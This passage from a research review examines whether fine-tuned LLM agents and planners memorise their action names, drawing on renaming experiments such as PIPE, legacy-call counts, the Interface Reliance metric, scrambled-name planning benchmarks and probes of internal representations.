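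Reinforcement learning does not guarantee transfer between environments either. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in one environment and tested them in four others. When a Qwen2.5-7B agent was trained in BabyAI, a grid world, its score there rose from 67.0 to 88.8, but its score in an online shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. The task and the commands changed together, so the experiment does not show which one caused the fall. Written reasoning seems to matter too. Liu and colleagues found that step-by-step thinking during reinforcement learning did not always raise scores in the training environment but was crucial for maintaining them in other environments. This is another reason not to credit the algorithm alone when a reasoning model beats an answer-only one.

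### Renamed tools and varied names

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test of renaming in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use software tools for looking up places and doing calculations, once by imitation and once with GRPO, using similar amounts of compute. In one test, they replaced the tool names with random identifiers such as "Tool_2A3D" but kept the documentation describing what each tool did.

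Both agents lost accuracy, and both became less robust as training went on. The supervised agent lost more accuracy and made more invalid calls. Reinforcement learning therefore reduced the failure but did not eliminate it, much as with Qwen in Sokoban.

Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to penalties for failed calls, which they say force an agent to study the descriptions. But the tool names stayed fixed during training, so an agent could avoid the penalties just as well by memorising the names. If the penalties did force agents to read the descriptions, longer training should have made the reinforcement learning agent more robust to new names, but it made the agent less robust.

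Their remedy is to vary the training data, including the tools' names and descriptions, but they apply it only to supervised training. They also report its effect on a different test, in which a tool keeps its familiar name but its description forbids using it. After 800 updates, scores on this test had fallen by 50.4 percentage points with ordinary supervised training and by 14.9 when the names and descriptions varied.

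Some evidence suggests that varied data help reinforcement learning too. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took an existing GRPO recipe for tool use and replaced its 4,000 clean examples with altered ones, keeping the code and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model the same. Accuracy on clean tests stayed at about 0.64, but the new agent recovered about 27% of the accuracy lost to misleading tool names and descriptions. Only two of the 16 kinds of alteration shortened the correct tool's name. The rest included typing errors, paraphrases and duplicate tools, so the improvement may not come from varied names.

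*AdaReasoner* (2026), which trains models to solve visual problems with tools, comes closer to prompt diversity. Like *Hammer*, it randomises the names of tools and their arguments during training. A direct test would be to train two agents by reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint, one with fixed action names and one with varied names, and then rename the actions for both. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Lv and colleagues ran that comparison, and Zhou and colleagues changed too many other things at once.

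## Do the findings hold for agents in larger environments?

Sokoban has four commands, and a whole board fits in a few lines of text. Agents that tidy a simulated house, shop online or query a database often have more commands and need more steps, and they usually write a thought before each action. Renaming the commands can hurt these agents too, but the effect ranges from near-total failure to no measurable change, and the agents that fail do not always do so by repeating their old commands.

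### Rewording commands in a simulated house

ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores. The agent gets a task such as putting a pan on the dining table and types commands such as "go to desk 1". Fu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRefine*, reworded the commands in four ways and adjusted the environment to match:

- "using" instead of "with" in the commands for cleaning, heating and cooling an object;
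- "move to" instead of "go to";
- "from desk 1 take mug 1" instead of "take mug 1 from desk 1";
- no space between an object's name and its number, as in "desk1".

Only "move to" strictly renames an action, but all four perturbations leave the house and the chores unchanged. The paper's fifth perturbation is a different kind of experiment, in which Fu and colleagues removed the ALFWorld examples from the training data, retrained the agents and tested them with the original commands.

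They compared three trained agents built on Llama-3-8B. Agent-FLAN and AgentGym, which follow other groups' training methods, had practised in ALFWorld. AgentRefine, their own agent, had not. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Agent | Original | "using" | "move to" | "from … take" | No space | Retrained without ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2 | 21.6 | 51.4 | 27.6 | 52.2 | 1.5 |
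| AgentGym | 61.9 | 29.1 | 49.2 | 32.8 | 38.8 | 5.9 |
| AgentRefine | 44.8 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 54.5 | 45.5 | 44.8 (no change) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.4 | 23.1 | 24.6 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 22.4 (no change) |

The published averages, 36.9 for Agent-FLAN and 48.5 for AgentRefine, cover all six columns, including the original score and the retraining. The averages over the four rewordings alone are 38.2 and 50.4. The two extra columns nearly cancel out for Agent-FLAN, so the comparison between the agents hardly changes.

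The retraining result helps to interpret the others. Removing 672 of Agent-FLAN's 34,440 training examples left it almost unable to do the chores, so nearly all of its skill in ALFWorld came from those examples. A good part of that skill survived the rewordings. An agent that only repeated memorised phrases should have done worst with "move to", since nearly every chore involves moving around, yet Agent-FLAN still completed half of them. (If the adjusted environment still accepted "go to", this would be weaker evidence.)

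AgentRefine's steady scores are less impressive than they look, because the agent never trained in ALFWorld and so had no ALFWorld commands to memorise. Fu and colleagues trained it on episodes that GPT-4o wrote in thousands of invented settings, each with its own list of actions, which resembles prompt diversity. The episodes also contain mistakes and corrections, which Fu and colleagues credit with making the agent more robust. In one of their experiments, however, removing the corrections lowered scores less than halving the number of training examples did. With 8,000 examples, the agent scored between 40.2 and 56.7 on the four rewordings, and without the corrections it scored between 38.8 and 53.7. Halving the number of examples lowered the range to between 13.4 and 41.8.

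All the scores in the table come from one run over 134 chores in which the agent always picked the most probable token. When Fu and colleagues let the agents pick tokens with some randomness and averaged ten runs with the original commands, Agent-FLAN scored 54.7 and AgentRefine 60.1, which reverses their order in the table. Agent-FLAN's falls to 51.4 and 52.2 are only a little larger than the effect of changing how it picks tokens, but its falls to 21.6 and 27.6 are much larger.

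*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for the three trained agents that are identical to the earlier ones, so its table is not an independent repeat. It also adds a new system, in which a separate model chooses the best of five attempts. This system scored 48.5 to 54.5 on the four rewordings.

### Renaming actions in sixteen environments

In February 2026, Gu and colleagues published a broader test called PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation). It places a small program between the agent and an existing environment, which stays the same. The program replaces the action names in the prompt and in later observations, then translates the agent's calls back before passing them to the environment. If the agent uses an original name, the program returns an error.

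Each environment has a synonym version, where "go to" becomes "navigate to" and "search" becomes "find" or "query", and a symbol version, where the actions are usually called z1, z2 and so on. Several reviewers checked that each synonym kept the original meaning and didn't make the action easier or harder to understand.

The protocol keeps the descriptions of what the actions do, but these do not always remain usable. In the original prompt for TextCraft, a game about making objects from ingredients, the agent can "get" an object from the inventory. In the symbol version, it can "z1 an object" from "the z2". The old name served as the description, so replacing it removed much of the explanation.

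Gu and colleagues applied PIPE to six environments from the AgentBench collection and ten from the AgentGym collection, which also supplied the training data for the AgentGym agent in the ALFWorld table. Each collection has its own version of ALFWorld and of the online shop WebShop. The trained agents had learned by imitating *trajectories*, which are records of another model working through tasks step by step.

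For AgentBench, Gu and colleagues tested agents that other groups had already trained and compared them with OpenAI models. WebShop produced the largest falls:

| Agent in AgentBench's WebShop | Original | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7b | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14b | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| AgentLM-70b | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
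| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |

The three AgentLM models, which are versions of Llama 2, all nearly stopped working, regardless of size. The OpenAI models mostly kept their scores, though GPT-5-mini also failed when the actions were renamed with symbols. In other AgentBench environments, the effects were milder and less consistent. In a database environment, renaming the actions with synonyms cut AgentLM-70b's score from 42 to 2, while the scores of the two smaller versions did not fall.

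Gu and colleagues note that Agent-FLAN's scores often fell less than those of the AgentLM models. Its training method is meant to separate learning an answer format from learning to reason, which may have helped. But even with the original names, it scored 0 in AgentBench's ALFWorld and 2.5 on questions about a knowledge graph, so those scores could hardly fall.

The AgentBench comparison mixes the effect of training with differences between companies' models. The AgentGym experiments avoid this problem because Gu and colleagues fine-tuned four open models themselves and tested each one before and after. The table shows the results for two of these models in three environments, including SciWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments.

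| Environment and model | Before: original | Synonyms | Symbols | After: original | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld, Qwen3-8B | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| SciWorld, Gemma3-4B | 48.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 | 82.2 | 53.0 | 51.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 46 | 47 | 52 | 51 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma3-4B | 7.5 | 7 | 5 | 30.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-8B | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
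| WebShop, Gemma3-4B | 28.3 | 11.6 | 16.1 | 85.8 | 50.6 | 75.0 |

In SciWorld, part of what the models learned carried over to the new names. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score by 26 points with the original names, 12 with synonyms and 9 with symbols. Across all four models, the gain with new names was about a sixth to a half of the gain with the original names. A policy that only repeated its old commands could not have gained anything with the new names, so these agents lie somewhere between policies A and B.

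In ALFWorld, training could lower a model's score when the actions were renamed. Qwen3-8B gained 5 points with the original names, but scored 10.5 points below the untrained model with synonyms and 14.5 points below it with symbols. Gemma3-12B rose from 22.5 to 46 with the original names, but fell from 27 to 13 with symbols. Someone choosing between the trained and untrained versions by their scores with the original names would pick the one that did worse under these renamings.

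The WebShop results were the opposite. The trained Qwen3-8B scored above 80 under all three sets of names, while the untrained model never reached 15. AgentBench uses the same shop and the same two actions, but there the AgentLM models' scores collapsed. The AgentGym agents started from models about two years newer, were trained on 3,930 shopping trajectories instead of 351, and were given different synonyms ("find" and "press" instead of "query" and "select"). Any of these differences might explain the contrast, but the experiments do not separate them.

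One AgentGym environment, Maze, is close to Sokoban. The agent moves up, down, left or right through a maze, and the renamed versions use compass directions or z1 to z4. Fine-tuning made the two Qwen models much worse at this game (Qwen3-8B fell from 80 to 16 with the original names), so their scores are weak evidence about the effect of renaming. But none of the trained agents went back to the old direction commands, whereas the answer-only Sokoban models almost always did. The maze agents write a thought before each action, which also helped the Sokoban models.

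### Calling commands that no longer exist

A *legacy call* is an attempt to use an action name from training that the current environment no longer accepts. Counting these calls gives more direct evidence that an agent has memorised its commands than a drop in score does, much as the fake environment did for Sokoban.

In one ALFWorld episode with renamed actions, the agent had to examine a CD by the light of a desk lamp. It wrote "go to desk 1" and got an error message that "go to" was invalid and that it should use "navigate to" instead. The agent's next action was "go to drawer 1", even though the prompt had also given the correct command at the start.

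This happened most in SciWorld. The table gives the average number of legacy calls per task there:

| Model | Before: synonyms | Before: symbols | After: synonyms | After: symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 3.69 | 6.70 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.00 | 3.90 | 5.31 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.15 | 0.01 | 13.22 | 14.27 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 8.27 | 11.37 |

Training clearly caused the models to use the old names, since each model almost never used them before training. The counts are not rates, though. An agent that gets stuck can repeat the same invalid call until it runs out of steps, so 14 calls with old names may all be repeats of a single command. Gemma3-4B still scored above 50 in SciWorld, where agents get partial credit, so it must have used many of the new names correctly.

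Renaming actions with synonyms can trigger old commands more often than renaming them with symbols. In WebShop, the trained Gemma3-4B made 4.02 calls to old commands (legacy calls) per task with synonyms and 0.09 with symbols, and its score was also lower with synonyms. In ALFWorld, it made 5.51 legacy calls per task with synonyms and 2.08 with symbols. A prompt containing "press" still looks much like the training prompt, which may lead the agent to use "click", whereas a prompt full of symbols such as z1 and z2 looks unfamiliar. But ALFWorld scores were lower with symbols despite fewer legacy calls, so the agent must also have failed in other ways.

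Models can learn some of the old names outside agent training. In AgentGym's database environment, the agent puts its query in a code block labelled "sql", and the synonym version changes the label to "query". Even before fine-tuning, Gemma3-4B used the old label 6.91 times per task. Programmers commonly label SQL code this way, so the model had probably learned the label from its general training data.

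### Measuring the preference for old names

In the tests above, the old names do not work. Gu and colleagues also measured which names an agent prefers when both the original names and their synonyms work. They listed each action under both names and ran every task twice, once with the original names first and once with the synonyms first. This way, an agent that always took the first name on the list would not appear to prefer either set.

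For task $k$, let $n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}$ and $n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}$ be the number of calls under the old and new names. *Interface Reliance* (IR) over $K$ tasks is

$$\text{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}+\alpha}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}+\alpha}\right).$$

The constant $\alpha$, usually 1, prevents division by zero. A result of 1 from the formula means no overall preference, and higher results mean a preference for the old names. The main text averages the counts from the two runs before applying the formula, while an appendix averages the two logarithmic scores, which can give a somewhat different result.

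Suppose an agent makes one call in the first task, under the new name, and 20 calls in the second task, all under old names. The ratios are $(0+1)/(1+1) = 0.5$ and $(20+1)/(0+1) = 21$. Their ordinary average is 10.75, almost all of it from the second task. IR uses the geometric mean, which is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 21} \approx 3.2$. Gu and colleagues observed these two cases with GPT-3.5-turbo and use them to argue for the geometric mean, since agents tend to stick with whichever name they use first. The geometric mean reduces the influence of long tasks but does not remove it. Here the agent chose each set of names in one task, but its IR is well above 1 because the task with the old names was longer.

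Training raised IR most in SciWorld and ALFWorld:

| Model | SciWorld: before | After | ALFWorld (AgentGym): before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 | 2.65 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.79 | 3.94 | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.88 | 7.69 | 0.99 | 4.37 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.22 | 4.20 | 0.99 | 1.75 |

The SciWorld results are the most convincing in the study, because all three measures are consistent. After training, the agents preferred the old names when they had a choice, kept using them after those names stopped working, and lost 21 to 31 points, averaged over the two renamed versions.

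The highest IR values come from AgentBench's version of ALFWorld, with 15.5 for AgentLM13b (apparently the same model as AgentLM-14b) and 9.9 for AgentLM70b. In that environment, PIPE renames only the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION", which the agent writes before its reasoning and its command. The synonyms are "THINK" and "MOVE". These values therefore do not measure the effect of renaming the household commands.

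The highest possible IR depends on the length of the tasks, because an agent that uses only old names, $n$ times in every task, has an IR of $1 + n/\alpha$. AgentLM13b's IR of 15.5 therefore does not mean a preference twice as strong as Gemma3-4B's 7.69 in SciWorld. AgentLM13b's IR was 15.5 with $\alpha = 1$, 29.8 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 8.3 with $\alpha = 2$. All three values fit an agent that used the old names every time, about 14 or 15 times per task, so its IR was close to the highest possible for tasks of that length.

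An IR above 1 can also occur without training on trajectories. GPT-3.5-turbo, which Gu and colleagues count as untrained, scored 2.72 in an environment where one of the old action names was "bash", the name of a very common command-line program.

### When a score collapses without a preference for old names

AgentLM13b and AgentLM70b had IR values of 1.00 and 0.93 in AgentBench's WebShop. When the same synonyms were the only valid names, AgentLM13b's score fell from 61.2 to 4.44 and AgentLM70b's from 50.2 to 2.33. If the agents had strongly preferred "click" to "select", that preference should have shown when both names were available. A preference for old names may therefore not explain the largest drop in the study.

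An agent that makes no recognisable calls under either name also gets an IR of 1, because the ratio is then $(0+\alpha)/(0+\alpha)$. AgentLM13b's IR was 1.00 for all three settings of $\alpha$, which is consistent with either no recognisable calls or an even split between the names. The prompt may have confused the agent, since it lists every action twice and so looks unlike the training prompt. The raw counts would show which explanation is right, but the published IR values do not include them.

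An agent can fail even when it uses the new action names, as an example from AgentBench's database environment shows. The agent had to find the total number of Olympic medals won by the United States. The actions had been renamed "Execute", for running a query, and "Reply", for giving the answer. The agent chose "Reply" without first running a query, and its answer was "Total", a column heading. It then invented more questions from the user and answered those too, and the environment could not interpret the output. Renaming seems to have disturbed the whole pattern of the interaction, so training on a fixed prompt may make more than the agent's choice of command words depend on that prompt.

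Another experiment makes the WebShop collapse harder to explain. AgentLM-7B, the shopping agent that Tajdini and colleagues tested with synonyms, was also given neutral names and a program that translated its calls back. It earned 75.7 without further training, close to its original 78.9. The same model scored 2.4 with the names z1 and z2 in PIPE, so meaningless names are not enough to cause the collapse. PIPE deliberately rejects every old name. If the translation program accepted "click", the agent could carry on as before, which could account for much of the difference. Small differences in the prompt could also matter.

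### More commands, longer tasks or longer training?

Gu and colleagues suggest that agents fall back on memorised names in what they call "high-pressure" environments, where agents have to learn many commands from little data. They argue that an agent has more opportunity to learn what each command does when there are few commands and plenty of examples. They base this on a comparison across environments and did not vary the number of commands in a controlled way.

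The ten AgentGym environments allow a rough check. The last two columns give the change in score after renaming, in points, averaged over the four open models and both kinds of new name.

| Environment | Commands | Training trajectories | Average rounds | Change before training | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 26 | 2,120 | 19.9 | −5.8 | −26.2 |
| Weather | 19 | 311 | 5.5 | −2.5 | −5.6 |
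| ALFWorld | 13 | 2,420 | 13.3 | +0.5 | −18.9 |
| BabyAI | 8 | 810 | 5.7 | +4.9 | −4.1 |
| Maze | 4 | 215 | 4.3 | −4.0 | +1.5 |
| TextCraft | 3 | 374 | 8.0 | −5.0 | −5.8 |
| WebShop | 2 | 3,930 | 5.1 | −3.6 | −10.5 |
| Movie | 1 | 215 | 3.9 | +3.8 | −8.1 |
| SQLGym | 1 | 3,000 | 1.0 | −4.6 | +0.1 |
| Wordle | 1 | 955 | 4.2 | −2.5 | −3.0 |

SciWorld and ALFWorld fit the explanation, but Weather does not. Weather agents answer questions with 19 functions and had about 16 training trajectories per function, compared with 82 per command in SciWorld, so Weather should be among the worst cases. Instead, its scores fell only slightly. That could be luck, since the scores come from only 20 tasks, but the trained agents also made almost no legacy calls there (at most 0.05 per task). The collapse in AgentBench's WebShop, which has only two actions, does not fit either.

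Task length fits the results from these ten environments better. The two environments with by far the longest tasks had the two largest falls. Each extra step is another chance to use an old name, and every rejected call wastes a step. The wording of the commands may matter too. SciWorld and ALFWorld use everyday phrases such as "pick up" and "go to", while Weather uses function names such as "get_elevation", which a model may be more likely to copy from the list it is given. Ten environments that differ in so many ways are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

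More training had no consistent effect. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight epochs (passes over the data) and tested it after each one. In AgentBench's database environment, early training raised the original score and IR but lowered the scores with new names. Those lowered scores later recovered and the gap narrowed, even though every epoch used the same fixed names. In an environment for operating a Linux computer, the recovery was weaker and appeared mainly with symbols. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that the habit is harder to overcome when the names have no meaning, but a recovery mainly with symbols suggests the opposite. In SciWorld, the gap remained for all eight epochs with both Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B.

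Training for longer is therefore not a reliable fix. Gu and colleagues propose giving the agent more examples of each command, for instance by splitting long trajectories into simpler ones that each focus on one tool, but they have not tested this.

MiniMax's *Aligning to What?*, an account of how the Chinese company trained its agent model M2, describes the developers' initial theory that an agent would generalise if they trained it with more tools. This theory appears under a heading that says true generalisation is about perturbation. In a later post on M2.1, MiniMax criticises a standard programming benchmark for usually testing a model with only one *scaffold*, the software that manages an agent's prompts and tools. Scores from a single scaffold do not measure how well the model works with others. These remarks are about an agent's surroundings in general, so they are only loosely related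 to action names.

### A robot that ignored the named object

The same suspicion arises for robots that follow written instructions. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a version of π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. This version had been fine-tuned on 5,000 simulated demonstrations of ten tasks, one of which was to put a particular fruit on a plate.

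The researchers left the scene alone and changed the fruit named in the instruction, for example from a pear to a peach that was also on the table. In 10 out of 10 episodes, the robot still reached for the original fruit. In a second test, they kept the instruction and swapped the positions of the named fruit and another object. The robot grasped the right fruit in only 3 of 18 episodes and otherwise reached for where it had been. The score may slightly understate how often the robot chose correctly, because it does not count failed attempts to pick up the right fruit.

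The second test rules out one explanation of the first result, that the robot ignored the instruction but recognised the usual fruit by sight. Such a robot would have followed the fruit to its new position. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised the layout of the scene.

Both tests change the correct movement along with the instruction or the scene, so neither is a renaming. A renaming test would teach the robot a new word for the pear and check that it still picked up the pear. The prompt swap is closer to the swapped Sokoban commands, where a familiar word stays valid but now calls for a different action.

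The researchers also checked whether the model's internal activity reflected the instruction. They used linear probes, simple formulas that estimated from this activity how much of the task remained. An ordinary probe gave almost the same estimate after they changed the object in the instruction. The estimate from a second probe, trained partly on mismatched instructions and applied to a deeper layer, did change. Some information about the new wording had therefore reached that layer, even though the robot kept reaching for the original fruit.

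## Does renaming leave the task equally hard for a language model?

A program that solves Sokoban by search does the same work whether the command for up is "Up", "1" or "lamp", because renaming doesn't change the puzzle's arrangements, dead ends or solutions. Together, these make up its *structural difficulty*. But renaming can increase the *linguistic difficulty*, which is the extra work a language model has to do because the problem comes in unfamiliar words.

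To move left under the numerical mapping, a model has to find "3 means left" in the prompt and write "3", and it has to repeat this kind of lookup for every move. If the new name is an ordinary word, its usual meaning may also interfere. If a model translates each move correctly with probability $q$, and one wrong move is fatal, renaming multiplies its success rate by $q^n$ over $n$ moves. With $q = 0.98$, this factor is 0.82 for 10 moves and 0.36 for 50. An agent that reads the mapping, like policy A, could therefore lose much of its score without having memorised anything.

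### Scrambled names in planning research

Planning researchers have scrambled names for years, and their results suggest how large this effect can be. They usually write problems in PDDL, a formal language that defines each action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. One standard problem is Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks. PlanBench, a collection of planning tests for language models, includes a version with scrambled names called Mystery Blocksworld. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) print the same small problem in both versions. Block C starts on A, with B beside them, and the goal is a stack with C at the bottom, A in the middle and B on top.

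| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| unstack C from A | feast C from A |
| put down C | succumb C |
| pick up A | attack A |
| stack A on C | overcome A from C |
| pick up B | attack B |
| stack B on A | overcome B from A |

This requires more of a model than the Sokoban test. The facts have new names too, so "A is on C" becomes "A craves C" and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The model is also never told that "attack" means "pick up". It is told only what must be true before an attack and what is true afterwards, so it must either plan with these definitions or work out what the new names stand for.

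On puzzles with four blocks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 92% of the ordinary version and 18% of the disguised one. QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, solved 96% and 35%, and its average reasoning grew from about 3,600 tokens to 16,200. Kharlapenko and colleagues had not fine-tuned either model on Blocksworld commands. However, their ordinary prompt explains the rules in everyday English, while the disguised one gives formal lists of conditions, and this difference, rather than the renaming, could account for part of the drop in scores.

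### What stronger models lose

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* and have since extended it to 2026 models. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight planning domains, including Sokoban. They gave the models these problems in PDDL, both with the original names and with every action, fact and object name replaced by a random string. The models could not use tools, and a validation program checked their plans.

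| Planner | All 360 problems: original names | Random strings | Change | 45 Sokoban problems: original names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% | 15 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% | 15 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% | 11 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% | 0 | 0 |
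| Scorpion Maidu (a search program) | 234 | 234 | 0 | 22 | 22 |

The search program solves the same problems with or without renaming, as it should. Every language model that could solve any of the problems scored lower after renaming, though the best one dropped only a little. DeepSeek-R1's Sokoban score fell to zero even though nobody had fine-tuned it on fixed commands for this experiment, so a score of zero after renaming is not enough to show that a model has memorised its commands.

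Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens on the scrambled problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. Some of the difficulty added by renaming therefore shows up as extra computation rather than a lower score. A model that answers in a single word cannot compensate by reasoning for longer.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning also showed that it often recognised the disguised problem. For instance, it identified Sokoban from the grid and the pushing, even though every name was scrambled. It consistently recognised four domains and never recognised the other four, so prior knowledge of these puzzles might have helped it. The totals give little evidence of that, because the number of solved problems fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it did not.

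*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) goes further than renaming and turns Blocksworld into a problem about rewriting an abstract graph. In this version, Gemini 3 Pro began to fail occasionally when the goal contained about 90 blocks, whereas in ordinary Blocksworld it still found optimal plans for more than 100. The earlier failures may not come from the names, since the whole presentation of the problem changed.

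Renaming hurts weaker models more. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, each time replacing a larger share of the names of actions and predicates (types of fact, such as "on") with meaningless tokens. The shortest plan for each problem stayed the same length.

| Names replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
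|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plans | 67.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 40.0% |

The number of solved problems fell from 27 (95% interval for the solve rate, 52% to 80%) to 16 (26% to 55%). With so few problems, the size of the effect is uncertain. More of the model's plans contained malformed actions or actions that were impossible at that point, but it never refused to answer.

Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole fall to how easily the model can interpret the names. They are right that the structure of the problems cannot explain it, but the model may also have reverted to the usual Blocksworld words. Their checker rejects any action name that does not belong to the renamed problem, so a plan that uses "stack" fails just as a plan with a nonsensical action does. Counting old names separately, like the legacy calls in the previous section, would distinguish these two kinds of failure.

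Using the same problems each time was important. Another of their tests used separately generated sets, and the same model solved 30% of 40 ordinary problems and 35% of 40 disguised ones. The disguised set may have been easier, so this result is not good evidence that disguise does no harm.

### Some names are harder than others

Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 20 sets of names with QwQ-32B, renaming both the actions and the facts. Its accuracy ranged from 5% to 65%. These are some of the results:

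| Names for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |

The model did worst when the new names were related to each other in a different way, as gardening terms are. The set in which "release" means pick up and "grasp" means put down nearly reverses the usual meanings, like the swapped Sokoban commands in the second section. QwQ solved only 7% of the puzzles with these names, even though it had not been fine-tuned on the original commands. A trained agent that fails a swap might therefore be failing because reversed names make the task harder, rather than because it memorised its commands.

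The 65% for random strings is probably inflated. With these names, QwQ identified the puzzle as Blocksworld and reasoned for only about 2,000 tokens, which suggests that its training data included something similar. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that random strings are as hard for language models as Corrêa and colleagues suppose. Gemini's small drop in performance with random strings may not hold for words with misleading meanings.

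Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, used reinforcement learning to train a small model to invent names that make a planner fail. They used a solver to check that every renamed problem could still be solved. The table gives success rates when the planner had one attempt.

| Task | Planner | Original names | Random English words | Names from the trained model |
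|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock a door | o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Go to an object | DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Go to an object | o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld | o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

The extra difficulty that renaming adds therefore depends on the model, the task and the particular words, so a tester cannot measure it once and subtract it from every result.

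Feedback reduces the drop in score caused by renaming for some models. When DeepSeek-R1 could make up to three attempts at Blocksworld, with a checker pointing out its mistakes, its score with the most harmful names rose from 33% to 76%. For o4-mini, the same help raised the score only from 40% to 44%.

Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess the ordinary meaning of each strange name. It recovered most of them, even from vocabularies it had failed to plan with, and it planned well once the problem had been rewritten with its own guesses. The model could therefore translate and plan separately, but it often failed when it had to do both at once.

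The renamings used for agents are mostly milder, because the prompt usually explains what each new name does.

### Inside a model as it reasons

Kharlapenko and colleagues also examined how QwQ's internal activity changes while it works with renamed actions. Each layer of the model represents a token as a vector, a long list of numbers. They averaged the vectors for an action's name over a short stretch of the reasoning and then subtracted the mean of all four actions:

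$$\tilde{r}_a = r_a - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{a'} r_{a'}$$

The result $\tilde{r}_a$ captures what distinguishes action $a$ from the other three. If the model learns what an action does regardless of its name, the vectors for "attack" and "illuminate" should become more alike, because both words stand for picking up a block, each in a different set of names.

The vectors for different names of the same action became more similar during the reasoning. This levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, around the time QwQ stopped examining single actions and began to combine them into plans. Meanwhile, the vectors for different actions moved apart. The base model from which QwQ was trained showed nearly the same pattern when it processed QwQ's reasoning. The adaptation therefore seems to be a general property of such models, and the reasoning model's advantage is that it writes the long text that allows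 the adaptation.

To test whether this helps to solve puzzles, the researchers took vectors from late in successful solutions and mixed them into an early part of the reasoning on other puzzles. Averaged over 14 sets of names, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points in the three of eight conditions that reached statistical significance, but none of the three would remain significant after a standard correction for eight tests. For the original Mystery Blocksworld names, the gain was as high as 11 points, but that is the best result from four layers. Subtracting the vectors lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones did.

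In an exploratory test, giving an action a different action's vector in later layers helped about as much as giving it the right one. The experiments provide good evidence that the representations change, but only weak evidence that this change makes the model succeed.

### An earlier version of the dispute

An unfamiliar version of a task may be harder for reasons unrelated to memorisation, an objection that predates these agent tests. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) changed an assumption behind familiar tasks, for example by rotating the directions in a spatial problem. Language models did much worse on these *counterfactual tasks*, though usually better than chance. The researchers also gave the models a *counterfactual comprehension check*, a set of simple questions about the new assumption. Where a model passed the check but did worse on the task, they concluded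 that its ability to solve that kind of task in the abstract was limited.

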